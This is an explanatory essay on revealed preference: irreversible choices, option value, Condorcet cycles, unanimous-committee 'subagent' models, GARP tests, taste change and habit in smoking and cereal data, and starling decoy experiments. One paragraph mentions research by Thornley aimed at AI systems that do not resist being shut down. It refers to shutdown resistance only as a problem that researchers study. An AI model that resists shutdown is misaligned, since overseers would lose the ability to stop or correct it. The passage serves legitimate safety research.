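A tester could ask the agent about all three pairs, then draw one pair at random and give her only the option she chose from it. Halevy did the same with his students' old and new answers. No trade follows, and no answer removes an option from another question. If her answers still form a cycle, she can't be giving them to protect herself from a later trade. If they don't, she may have a coherent ranking, or she may have remembered her first two answers and chosen the third to fit them.

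## What do irreversible choices and path dependence change?

A waiter can take a cup of coffee away and offer the same choice again tomorrow, but many choices can't be repeated like this. Someone who leaves a job or sells a house can rarely get back to where she was, so an observer sees her choose once. Her choice also depends on where each option leads.

### Moving somewhere worse on purpose

Suppose a shop assistant would like to drive trains, but the railway only hires drivers who have spent a year as trainees. A year in the shop is worth 5 to her, a year of training 2 and a year of driving 9. The shop will fill her post as soon as she leaves.

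| Years until she retires | Total if she stays | Total if she trains | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | The shop |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | Training |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | Training |

If she leaves with three years to go, an observer might wrongly record that she prefers being a trainee to working in the shop. If he also saw her refuse the same offer with one year to go, he might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

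She is in the same position as nostalgebraist's agent in *a confusion about preference orderings*, which can get from A to its favourite state, C, only through the worse state B. If it can plan at all, it should move to B. It prefers C to A only in the sense that it would pick C if it could have either and nothing happened afterwards, while whether it can get from A to C depends on the world.

An observer could insist that agents always move towards what they prefer, and so count B as preferred to A whenever the agent moves from A to B. nostalgebraist objects that a person's preferences would then change every time she thought of a new plan with several steps. The observer would also lose the distinction between what she wants and what she puts up with to get it, which Ngo's equation for world-states preserved. The shop assistant's yearly scores of 5, 2 and 9 are like Ngo's fixed values,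 and an observer can learn something only about the totals from her move.

To learn about the jobs themselves, the observer can change what follows them. If the railway announces that it will never hire another driver, and she believes it, she will stay in the shop however many years she has left. He has to try this before she leaves, because she will never again be able to choose between the two jobs.

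### Waiting before an irreversible choice

An agent that stays where it is can be just as misleading. Suppose a landowner values her marsh at 50. A hotel there would be worth 100 to her if the government builds a new road nearby and 20 if it doesn't, and she thinks both outcomes are equally likely. Building the hotel would permanently destroy the marsh.

If she builds now, she gets 60 on average. Waiting a year for the government's decision lets her build if the road is coming and keep the marsh if it isn't. That gives her 75 on average, or 70 after subtracting 5 for the delay, so she waits. Economists call the extra 10 an option value, because she gets it by keeping both options open.

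If the government approves the road, an observer will see her keep the marsh one year and build on it the next, even though her preferences about marshes and hotels haven't changed. Keeping the marsh the first year doesn't show that she prefers it to the gamble of building a hotel, since she would have built at once if that had been her only chance. She would also have built at once if she could have restored the marsh for free, because she could then have collected 75 on average without waiting.

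A landowner who keeps a marsh may love marshes, or she may be waiting to hear about a road. An observer can't tell which without removing the value of waiting, either by making her a now-or-never offer or by convincing her that no news is coming.

### One choice from each person

If nobody can make a choice twice, a researcher may put it to several similar people and treat their answers as one person's. Suppose A, B and C are pension plans that nobody can leave after joining. Three people have these rankings.

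| Person | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century as a problem for elections. They are also a problem for anyone who tests coherence by pooling different people's choices. All three people here are coherent, but a researcher who treated them as copies of one typical saver would conclude that this saver prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

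Asking more people doesn't solve this. With 300 savers, 100 with each ranking, the researcher could ask each saver one randomly chosen question. About two thirds of those asked would pick A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A.

The researcher could learn something from larger majorities, though. Someone with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if everyone has such a ranking, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. Here they add up to exactly that. If 80% of savers had agreed with each statement, the total would be 240%. At least 40% of savers would then have to have the cycle, since they agree with all three statements and everyone else agrees with at most two. The researcher still wouldn't know which savers had it, and he would have to assume that chance hadn't skewed his samples and that nobody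 was indifferent.

The same three people could form a committee. If they hold plan A for their members and decide by majority, they will vote two to one to pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. A group of coherent people can therefore fall for the stamp dealer's trick. But if any one of the three can veto a swap, the committee makes none of these swaps, because each would leave one person with a plan he likes less.

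### Groups in which everyone has a veto

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI researcher John Wentworth explains that he had hoped to treat a financial market as a single maximiser of expected utility, which would make it much easier to predict. He found that even an ideal market, from which nobody can extract free money, generally isn't such a maximiser. The usual arguments for utility functions assume that preferences don't depend on the path taken, but a market's preferences do. A year of trading could go two different ways and end with the same prices but different traders rich, and the market as a whole would then hold different assets.

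Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) generalizes this by modelling an agent as a committee that makes a swap only if every member accepts it. Suppose two members score four options as follows.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| A-minus | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The two members swap only when both gain. (Wentworth's members also accept swaps that leave them no worse off, but that makes no difference with these scores.) If they start with C and are offered A first, they take it and then refuse B, because member 1 would drop from 2 to 1. If they are offered B first, they take it and then refuse A, because member 2 would drop from 2 to 1. So the group ends up with whichever of A and B it is offered first.

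This group won't trade from A through B to A-minus, the route on which the fruit buyer might pay to get her own apple back. It refuses to trade A for B, and if it already has B, member 2 refuses to trade it for A-minus. Thornley's rule protects the fruit buyer only if she remembers what she has turned down, but these two members need to know only what they have now.

An observer who records only the offers and the results will see the group end up with A on Monday when it could have had B, and with B on Tuesday when it could have had A. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. The contradiction disappears if the observer also records what the group held when each offer arrived.

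Like the fruit buyer, the group has a preferential gap between A and B, so a small bonus won't make it switch. If the group holds A and the observer adds 0.5 to both members' scores for B, the group still keeps A, because switching would lower member 1's score from 2 to 1.5. The observer has to add more than 1 to B before the group will switch, and the same is true of A when the group holds B.

If A, B and C are the only options, a utility function could still describe the group by giving A and B the same number, assuming the group doesn't swap between options with equal numbers. Adding A-minus makes this impossible. The group has no preference between B and A, or between B and A-minus, so all three would need the same number. But both members prefer A to A-minus, so A would also need a higher number than A-minus.

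Wentworth proves that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. He suspects that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee, with competing wants as its members. The proof gives little support to that idea, because one person who swaps only for clear improvements would make the same choices. An observer would need evidence about the person's internal processes to tell whether competing wants produced those choices.

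Path dependence often comes from a hidden state, meaning something inside the agent that its choices change and the observer can't see. In a market, the hidden state is who owns how much. Wentworth also gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. He splits New York into two states, one for each route, and repeats this for other route-dependent preferences until none remain.

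This is a reasonable way to describe a market, since someone could in principle count what each trader owns. But an observer who is always allowed to divide states can excuse any behaviour, as Herb excused his by dividing Fiat shares in two. The observer can at least check the traveller's explanation, because it implies that she should choose New York again if he brings her from Washington again.

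### Would the members make a deal?

Wentworth later withdrew his claim that such groups have nothing to gain from a utility function, because Nate Soares, another AI researcher, had persuaded him that they lose something by having vetoes. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) explains this using an example of two friends who share a pizza. The argument works equally well with A, B and A-minus.

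Suppose the group has A-minus. It refuses to swap it for B, because member 1 would lose. If it had B, it would refuse to swap it for A, because member 2 would lose. But making both swaps would leave each member 0.5 better off than with A-minus. They could agree beforehand that member 1 will accept the first swap and member 2 the second.

The deal has to be fair to both of them, and its fairness depends on which offers they expect. Suppose the group is equally likely to start with A-minus or B and receives at most one offer. If it has B, someone will certainly offer A, but if it has A-minus, there is only a 50% chance that someone will offer B.

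| Agreement | Ends with A-minus | Ends with B | Ends with A | Member 1's average | Member 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.625 | 1.125 |
| Member 1 gives up his veto, and member 2 does so if a coin lands heads | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.375 | 1.375 |

Member 2 would reject the second agreement because he would give up B more often than he received it. With the coin, the group ends up with B exactly as often as without a deal, and a quarter of the time it gets A instead of A-minus. Both members gain 0.125 on average.

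If the coin lands heads, the group ranks A above B and B above A-minus. If it lands tails, the group still won't swap A for B or B for A, but it now ranks both above A-minus, so a utility function can give A and B the same number. Either way, a utility function can represent the group's preferences after the deal.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal of this kind is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The members should therefore keep making deals until a utility function represents the group's preferences. The same reasoning should apply to a single agent with incomplete preferences if it can commit in advance.

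They acknowledge several weaknesses. Their members consider only the next swap when they trade, but plan far ahead when they sign the deal. This is odd in a person, though it makes sense if a designer or evolution settles the preferences beforehand. The members also need to agree about which offers are likely. If member 2 expects offers of B to be much rarer than member 1 does, there may be no coin that both will accept.

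If the members think ahead while they trade, their scores for an option will reflect what they can swap it for. The two friends prefer sausage pizza to mushroom, but they might want a mushroom pizza if they can swap it with nearby vegetarians who have sausage. Mushroom becomes less appealing as the evening runs out or the vegetarians go home, so the friends would need to agree on a policy for these changing circumstances rather than a fixed choice of toppings.

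The deal also has to be binding, because once the group has B, member 2 would rather keep it than allow the swap to A. Both swaps must be possible too. If B is something permanent, such as a tattoo, nobody can swap it for A, so member 2 has nothing to offer member 1 in return for giving up the veto.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, makes the more basic objection that the argument assumes a short-sighted agent. Suppose a single agent has these incomplete preferences, holds A-minus and knows that B leads to A. It can compare whole plans before acting. Going to A beats keeping A-minus, so it rules out keeping A-minus and may then either stop at B or go on to A. Petersen proves that an agent that chooses this way, and breaks ties using its earlier options as Thornley's rule does, never ends up with a plan that another available plan beats. The proof also covers uncertain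 outcomes, and the agent still has no preference between A and B.

This answers Wentworth and Lorell for a single agent, but two real people would still need an agreement. Stopping at B is acceptable to the agent as a whole but would leave member 1 with 1 when he could have had 1.5, so he has good reason to veto the first swap unless member 2 has promised to allow the second.

In an exchange below Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that the agent's preferences might as well be complete once it has picked a plan, because it then sticks to that plan. Petersen's article compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. It might go to the water next time.

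Petersen seems right about what the mule prefers. Wentworth was concerned with what the agent will do, and that depends on the order of events. An agent that has A-minus and knows that B leads to A will always switch from A-minus to B, so an observer will record a firm preference for B over A-minus that the agent doesn't have. This is the same mistake the observer made about the shop assistant, and he can correct it in the same way, by closing the route from B to A.

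The dispute matters to AI researchers because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build systems that don't resist being shut down. Wentworth and Lorell thought their argument was a problem for that plan unless someone could answer it. Thornley (2025) is still pursuing the plan in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that an agent never prefers a longer one to a shorter one.

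### When does path dependence cost something?

An agent whose outcome depends on the path it took may not have lost anything. To tell whether it has, an observer must compare that outcome with the others the agent could have reached and knew it could reach. The agent has lost something if it prefers one of those to the outcome it got. The two-member group counts as preferring an alternative when both members prefer it.

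| What the observer sees | Has the group lost anything? |
|---|---|
| From C, it takes whichever of A and B comes first and then refuses the other | No, because one member would lose by swapping |
| It has A, could have kept it, and ends up with A-minus | Yes, because both members prefer A |
| It keeps A-minus and refuses B, knowing that it could have swapped B for A | Yes, because both members would have gained by going on to A |
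| It keeps A-minus and refuses B, not knowing that an offer of A would follow | It missed a gain, but its preferences needn't be to blame |
| It takes A-minus from C, and nobody ever offers A or B | No, because this was the best it could get |

The middle three rows all end with A-minus, so the observer can't judge the group by what it holds at the end. He has to know which offers it turned down, which offers would have followed, and what the members expected. An experimenter who makes the offers can announce them all in advance, but someone who studies a market or a career from the outside usually has to guess which other offers would have been made.

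The table also uses fixed scores for the members. If holding A for a year makes both members like it more, perhaps through habit, they will still refuse B, but partly because their scores have changed.

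## Can a change of taste be told apart from inconsistency?

Habit changes what people want, and economists have tried to measure such changes from household shopping records. These records include prices, which show how much the buyer paid and what else she could have afforded.

### Testing purchases with prices

Suppose that in March rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and a shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. In April the prices swap, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans.

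| Month | Cost of 2 rice, 4 beans | Cost of 4 rice, 2 beans | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $10 | $8 | 2 rice, 4 beans |
| April | $8 | $10 | 4 rice, 2 beans |

In March she could have bought the April basket and had $2 left for more food. If she always wants more, she must have strictly preferred the March basket. By the same reasoning, she strictly preferred the April basket in April. Her choices would not conflict if she had spent her $10 in April on 2 kilos of rice and 6 of beans, because that basket would have cost $14 in March.

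The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this comparison to chains. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Her purchases violate GARP if a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket A to basket B, but B is strictly revealed preferred to A. Unlike the strong axiom, GARP lets her switch between baskets that cost the same, since she may be indifferent between them.

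Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function and always wants more will satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse in 1967: if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function of this kind rationalises it. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, both conditions hold exactly when an observer can find a utility number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each period such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

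uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of period t − cost of basket t at those prices).

Here λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar in period t. For the shopper, the two inequalities are

u(April) ≤ u(March) − 2λ(March) and u(March) ≤ u(April) − 2λ(April).

Each basket would have to be worth less than the other, so no such numbers exist. When they exist, a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities. Each period then sets an upper limit on the utility of any basket x, equal to uₜ plus λₜ times how much more x costs, at that period's prices, than the basket bought. The lowest of these limits for each basket gives a utility function that fits all the purchases.

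This function is also continuous and concave. Concave means roughly that each extra helping is worth no more than the one before. Assuming these properties therefore doesn't rule out any purchases that weren't already ruled out.

A test of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) assumes that the utility function stays fixed, so it treats a kilo of rice in March and a kilo in April as the same good. If a shopper's choices across the two months violate GARP, she may have contradictory preferences, or she may have grown fonder of rice.

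### One changing taste

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, model a change of taste by adding one term to a fixed utility function:

uₜ(basket) = v(basket) + αₜ × (quantity of good 1).

The function v describes the shopper's underlying tastes, and αₜ is the extra utility she gets from each unit of good 1 in period t. Dividing αₜ by the utility of a dollar, λₜ, gives the change in her willingness to pay. Someone who would pay $1.50 more than usual for a kilo of rice behaves like someone with her usual tastes who faces a price $1.50 lower. Economists call this adjusted price a virtual price:

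virtual price = actual price − αₜ/λₜ.

Let r be the virtual price of rice in April. The April basket has a virtual cost of 4r + 2, and the March basket 2r + 4, so the March basket costs more whenever r is below 1. Rice actually costs $2, so r is below 1 if the shopper's willingness to pay for rice has risen by more than $1. In that case, she could not virtually afford the March basket in April, and the conflict disappears. For example, if her willingness to pay has risen by $1.50, the April basket has a virtual cost of $4 and the March basket $5.

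Utility functions that do this are easy to write down. In March, her utility could be the kilos of rice plus twice the kilos of beans. In April, each kilo of rice could add 3 more, making her utility four times the rice plus twice the beans. The highest utility she could afford is then 10 in March and 20 in April, and her purchases reach it in both months.

The same purchases would fit a shopper who had come to like beans less. If her willingness to pay for beans fell by more than $1 in April, their virtual price would rise above $2, and the March basket would again be unaffordable. Even an observer who is sure her tastes changed can't tell from these two baskets which taste changed.

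More generally, Adams and colleagues prove that if the quantity of one good differs in every period, changes in the taste for that good alone can rationalise any finite set of purchases. This holds even if there are hundreds of other goods and the shopper chooses among them at random.

The proof sets the virtual price of the chosen good so high that a basket with more of it always costs more. If rice has a virtual price of $10 in both months, the March basket has a virtual cost of $28 in March and the April basket $44. In April, the March basket costs $24 and the April basket $42. She can therefore only reveal a preference for a basket with more rice over one with less, and a ranking by kilos of rice can't contain a cycle, whatever else is in the baskets. The economist Hal Varian had already shown in 1988 that a record with one good's prices missing has the same problem, because the observer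 can fill in prices that remove every conflict.

Suppose instead that the shopper buys 3 kilos of rice in both months and the prices of beans and lentils swap. Whatever virtual price rice has, it adds the same amount to the cost of both baskets, so a new taste for rice can't remove the conflict in the choices of beans and lentils. More generally, if a household buys the same quantity of rice in several periods (in household records, most likely none), its purchases of other goods in those periods must satisfy GARP by themselves for a change in taste for rice to explain the data.

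Shah's method for representing any policy as utility maximisation needs a separate score for every history and action. Here the observer adds only one number per period, which lets one taste change freely while all others stay fixed. Even a shopper who chooses at random can then pass, so the test can't tell a change of taste from inconsistency.

### How much did British smokers change?

Adams and colleagues therefore ask how large the changes would have to be. They take tastes in one period as the baseline and compute the values of αₜ that satisfy a version of Afriat's inequalities with the smallest sum of squares.

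Which change counts as smallest depends on the units. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to the shopper in March. The smallest change in utility that fits her purchases is then 2 units per kilo of rice in April, equivalent to a $2 rise in willingness to pay, which takes the virtual price of rice down to zero. A rise of just over $1 would also fit, but it would require a larger change in utility, because each dollar would have to be worth much more to her in April. Adams and colleagues recognise that a quantity of utility has no clear behavioural meaning, so they report their results as changes in willingness to pay.

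They applied the method to tobacco in the UK between 1980 and 2000, when its relative price rose and people became more aware of its dangers. Their data came from a household spending survey, sampled every two years. They followed people who were 25 to 35 years old in 1980 and compared those who had left school by 15 with those who had stayed longer. Within each group they studied the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of tobacco's share of spending, which they called light, moderate and heavy smokers. The survey interviewed different households each year, so they had to assume that changes in taste didn't alter the order of smokers within a group.

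Explaining the fall in smoking required some change in taste as well as rising prices in every group. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes moved further away from tobacco for the more educated, a statistically significant difference that was not found among heavy smokers. For heavy smokers with less education, the change in taste since 1980 was indistinguishable from zero in several years.

Adams and colleagues then separated lighter drinkers from heavier ones, in case changes in drinking explained the results. They left light smokers out of this comparison because the more educated ones who drank little had bought almost no tobacco for most of the period, so the same quantity kept recurring. Education now made a significant difference only among moderate smokers who drank little. They conclude that education has a broader effect than these comparisons support.

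A change in taste is a plausible explanation here because evidence outside the spending records supports it. In 1996, 83% of more educated people and 72% of less educated people believed that smoking caused heart disease. Adams and colleagues compare health campaigns to a "taste-tax" because they raise the virtual price of tobacco as a tax raises its actual price. If tastes change enough, the price at which someone would still smoke as much as before can fall below zero, meaning she would have to be paid to do so.

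The calculation would also produce a smallest change for smokers who were simply inconsistent, so the figures can't rule out inconsistency. The study was also unlikely to detect a subtle inconsistency, because it divided spending into only two goods, tobacco and everything else. Hugh Rose showed in 1958 that with two goods, a cycle can't occur unless two baskets conflict directly, as the shopper's did.

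### When the future affects today's shopping

An observer might do better by specifying what makes tastes change. It isn't enough to say that they depend somehow on everything the person consumes over a lifetime. If rice in March and rice in April are different goods, a lifetime of shopping is a single choice from one budget, which can't be inconsistent.

Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, found that the problem remains under much stricter assumptions. He considered a kind of utility named after David Kreps and Evan Porteus, in which the value of a person's life from period t onwards is

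Vₜ = W(consumption in period t, expected value of Vₜ₊₁).

The function W is the same in every period. Past consumption doesn't matter, and the person never wants to abandon an earlier plan. Kubler also requires W to be smooth, bounded, strictly increasing and strictly concave, and requires an extra unit of future value to add less than one unit to present value.

These assumptions seem to leave little room for excuses. Yet Kubler proved that some function W fits any finite record of prices, purchases, incomes and investments, provided that:

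- the person stays within budget and consumes something in every period,
- the prices of investments offer no free money,
- the person makes no new investments in the last period of life, and
- the value of the remaining future differs between all the possible situations in which the record could end.

If there is no uncertainty, the record can end in only one situation, so the last condition always holds. With uncertainty, it can fail when the record runs to the end of the person's life, because the remaining future is then worth zero in every situation. Some choices can then be tested. Suppose a person will live for one more day, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. If consumption costs more to arrange in advance for a wet day than for a dry one, she shouldn't arrange to consume more if the day is wet than if it is dry. If the record stops before the end of her life and the observer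 doesn't know the value of what follows, even this test is unavailable.

So much behaviour fits because W allows current tastes to depend on future prospects. The shopper might prefer beans when she expects a comfortable year and rice when she expects a lean one. Her prospects differ between March and April, so her ranking of the two baskets can differ too.

Kubler recovers a test by assuming that a person's ranking of today's baskets stays the same whatever she expects later, a condition called weak separability. If there is more than one good, her purchases must satisfy a strengthened version of the strong axiom, which also requires her to buy different baskets at different prices. The rice and beans purchases violate this axiom. Weak separability doesn't help if there is only one good, because today's baskets can only be ranked from less to more.

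Kubler's result also implies that market purchases alone can't show that a person is time inconsistent, because his consumers, who are time consistent by definition, can reproduce any purchases made by someone who overvalues the present. Kubler notes that experiments and commitment devices might show it. Halevy's experiment could detect inconsistency because students ranked the same dated payments twice, which shoppers don't do. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2020), in *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, likewise used data from two experiments to test exponential discounting and some of its generalisations.

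### Habits with a limited memory

In 1952 Samuelson remarked that the wine he drank yesterday could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today. Crawford's *Habits Revealed* (2009) shows that an observer can test this kind of dependence if only a fixed number of past periods matter. In the simplest version, a smoker's utility this quarter depends on what she consumes now and how much she smoked last quarter. She foresees prices, plans for the effects of her habit, and discounts future utility at a constant rate.

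Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs $10. She might value the enjoyment it gives her now at $13, and expect it to make next quarter worse by the equivalent of $3. Crawford calls these two amounts shadow prices. After adjusting for interest, they must add up to the actual price:

price now = value of smoking now + value of its effect next quarter.

The observer sees only the $10 and has to find out whether some way of dividing it would make sense of her purchases. He treats last quarter's smoking as an extra good in this quarter's basket and looks for shadow prices at which none of her baskets conflict. These prices can't vary freely, because a lower value for smoking next quarter requires a higher value for smoking now.

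The search is difficult if the discount rate is also unknown, but the conditions are linear for any given rate. Crawford therefore uses linear programming to check, one rate at a time, whether suitable shadow prices exist. For tobacco, he tried quarterly discount factors from 0.95 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and required that past smoking not raise present utility.

The memory has to be shorter than the record. If habits last for R quarters, the observer needs the R quarters before each basket to describe it, so a record of T quarters leaves only T − R baskets to compare. In an eight-quarter record, a one-quarter habit leaves seven baskets, a seven-quarter habit leaves one, which can't conflict with anything, and an eight-quarter habit leaves none.

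Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco. The survey he used followed each household for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997 and divided its spending into 14 kinds of goods. He tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between households. For comparison, he also tested GARP and a life-cycle model without habits. GARP checks only how a household divides each quarter's budget. The life-cycle model also requires the household to spread its spending sensibly over time, and assumes that it has perfect foresight and can borrow without limit at the market interest rate.

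A high pass rate means little if almost anyone would pass, so Crawford also calculated how often each test would reject shoppers who spend at random. The last column below subtracts the random shoppers' pass rate from the households', following a measure proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten.

| Model | Households that pass | Random shoppers who pass | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
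| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Life-cycle, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits for all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Adding a one-quarter tobacco habit to the life-cycle model raises the pass rate fivefold, but the households pass no more often than random shoppers would. The two-quarter habit has better support, though four out of five random shoppers would pass that test too. GARP is also easy to pass when budgets change much more than relative prices, because the baskets a household bought in richer quarters were unaffordable in poorer ones, so its choices can hardly conflict.

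A household that fails the one-quarter test may still be consistent. Its habits may last longer than a quarter, or it may have faced different prices or interest rates from the national averages in the data. Crawford calculated how far the prices would have to differ for each failing household to pass. For about half of them, the difference was equivalent to changing the published interest rate by half a percentage point or less.

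### Can the whole past matter?

Crawford's test depends on limiting how the past can affect the present, but it needn't have a cut-off date. Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, let a smoker's entire history matter through a single number, which they call the stock of addiction:

stock next quarter = (1 − δ) × stock now + amount smoked now.

Here δ is the share of the stock that wears off each quarter. If δ is 0.7, a smoker with a stock of 10 who smokes 8 units will start the next quarter with 0.3 × 10 + 8 = 11. Her first cigarette always has some effect on her, but only by making this number slightly larger. If δ is 1, the stock is just what she smoked last quarter, and the model reduces to Crawford's, in which a habit lasts one quarter.

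Demuynck and Verriest used the 671 households in the Spanish survey that bought tobacco in all eight quarters. They estimated each household's initial stock from its smoking in the first two quarters, because the survey didn't record what people had smoked before it began. They also tested versions of each model in which a household might have been unable to borrow, since someone waiting for payday can look like someone whose tastes have changed. Each cell below gives the households' pass rate, followed by the random shoppers'.

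| Model | Unlimited borrowing | Possible borrowing limits |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle, no habits | 0.1% and 0.1% | 5.1% and 4.0% |
| One-quarter habit | 25.9% and 22.6% | 74.2% and 70.5% |
| Two-quarter habit | 94.0% and 95.7% | 99.7% and 99.5% |
| Stock of addiction | 52.6% and 37.6% | 86.9% and 78.9% |

The stock model beats random shopping by 15 points with unlimited borrowing and by 8 points when borrowing may be limited, the largest margins in the table. The two-quarter habit, which did best in Crawford's sample, does slightly worse than random shopping if borrowing is unlimited. Allowing for borrowing limits almost triples the pass rate for the one-quarter habit, but it raises the pass rate for random shoppers nearly as much. Looking for a plausible restriction on how the past affects current choices therefore seems more useful than adding allowances until most households pass.

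### Habit, anticipation or a full cupboard

Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, attaches habits to the characteristics of products, such as sugar and salt. A shopper who has developed a sweet tooth therefore keeps it when she changes brands. This limits how an observer can explain her choices, because a gram of sugar must have the same value to her in every cereal she buys that month, and the values of a box's contents must add up to its price.

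Auer tested the cereal purchases of 2,282 American households from 2010 and 2011, using 23 characteristics. Without habits, 52.37% of households passed. Allowing habits for sugar and sodium raised this to 54.69%, as 53 households passed only when habits were allowed. But the results are almost the same if only sugar is habit-forming (54.60%) or if all 23 characteristics are (54.69%), so they don't show which characteristics those households had a habit for.

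Most of the failures had little to do with the shoppers' consistency. If two cereals have the same measured characteristics but different prices, those characteristics can't explain both prices. Allowing for habits doesn't explain them either, because a habit would affect the value of both cereals equally. The difference might come from a shop's promotion or from a quality that Auer didn't measure. When Auer treated every product as a separate good and no longer required measured characteristics to explain prices, 99.56% of households passed the test that allowed for habits and 92.59% passed the one that didn't.

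Stockpiling can also look like a change of taste. A household that buys six boxes of cereal in a sale and none the next month might seem to have tired of cereal, when it still has four boxes in the cupboard. Auer combined purchases over longer periods, typically about three months, to reduce this problem, but notes that purchase records alone may not distinguish storage from habit.

Even if the observer knows exactly when people consume things, a habit can look the same as anticipation. Suppose someone drinks wine on Friday and Saturday, and enjoys the weekend less than if she had drunk on only one of those days. Saturday's wine may be less enjoyable because she remembers Friday's, or Friday's may be less enjoyable because she knows she will have more on Saturday.

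Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, prove that no finite record of prices, interest rates and consumption can distinguish these explanations within a common class of models. If u(today, yesterday) describes a person with a one-day habit and β is her daily discount factor, define a utility function for anticipation by

v(today, tomorrow) = β × u(tomorrow, today).

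This function assigns to Friday the utility that the habit function assigns to Saturday, with a discount for the extra day. Summed over time, the two functions contain the same terms except at the beginning and end, where they involve consumption outside the record. Any purchases that fit one explanation therefore fit the other. The proof assumes stable underlying tastes, perfect foresight, constant discounting and unlimited borrowing. An observer might be able to tell the explanations apart by making stronger assumptions about the shape of the utility functions, by recording consumption from the beginning, or by using a stock that sums up the whole past, as Demuynck and Verriest do.

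Changing someone's consumption without warning could help too. In Auer's example, a temporary tax reduces sugar consumption from 2 units to 1.8. If sugar creates a craving for more, consumption in the next period falls from 3 units to 2.9, even though the tax has ended. Without a habit, it would still be 3.

The same approach could separate habit from anticipation. Suppose an experimenter unexpectedly replaces Friday's wine with water and leaves the drinker's money and Saturday's options unchanged. Her choice on Saturday may change if she has a habit, but it shouldn't if wine affects her only through anticipation, because Friday's enjoyment is already over. A household survey doesn't allow this comparison, because it doesn't control what anyone consumed the day before.

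## What happened when experimenters controlled an animal's hunger?

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, controlled what caged starlings ate to find out whether animals that biologists had called irrational were merely hungrier in some tests than in others.

One example is a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her inconsistent, because she was hungry when she made the first choice and full when she made the other two.

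A researcher can avoid the problem with people by describing the three dishes and asking for all the comparisons within a minute. But a starling has to learn what each option offers by trying it many times, and most tries end with food. If one set of options is richer than another, the bird will be better fed when it is tested on the richer set.

### Two rewards and two decoys

Biologists often test animals by adding a decoy, an option worse than the ones already there. Suppose a bird picks X 60 times in 100 and Y 40 times. After the experimenter adds a decoy, the bird picks it 10 times in 100. Under the constant-ratio rule, the bird should divide the other 90 choices in the same ratio as before, 54 to X and 36 to Y. A weaker rule, regularity, requires only that the bird not pick X or Y more often than before, so the bird violates it if it now picks Y more than 40 times in 100.

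Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained starlings to peck coloured keys for food. A 60-second pause followed each reward.

| Key | Food | Delay | Food per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward | 5 units | 10 seconds | 4.3 units |
| Quicker reward | 2 units | 4 seconds | 1.9 units |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 seconds | 3.8 units |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 seconds | 0.9 units |

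The two main rewards give half a unit of food per second of delay, and the decoys give a quarter. This ratio usually predicts starlings' preferences well, so the decoys should be less attractive than either main reward. But once we count the pause, the slow decoy supplies four times as much food per minute as the small one, so birds that train with the slow decoy eat more.

The first experiment used ten birds and no decoys. The researchers gave the birds free food at regular intervals, five units at a time in one treatment and one unit in the other, to imitate what each decoy would have added to their diet. Every bird went through both treatments. The birds generally preferred the larger reward, and more strongly when they had eaten less.

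The second experiment used twelve other birds, which trained with each decoy in turn. Six ate whatever the keys delivered. The researchers gave the other six extra food so they ate the same amount whichever decoy they trained with. The table shows whether each group's preference between the two main rewards changed from one treatment to the other. F compares the size of the change with unexplained variation, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the treatment made no difference.

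| Birds | Decoys | Food intake | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Different | Larger reward more popular when intake was low (F = 12.1, p < 0.008) |
| 6 | Different | Different | Similar tendency (F = 7.4, p = 0.06) |
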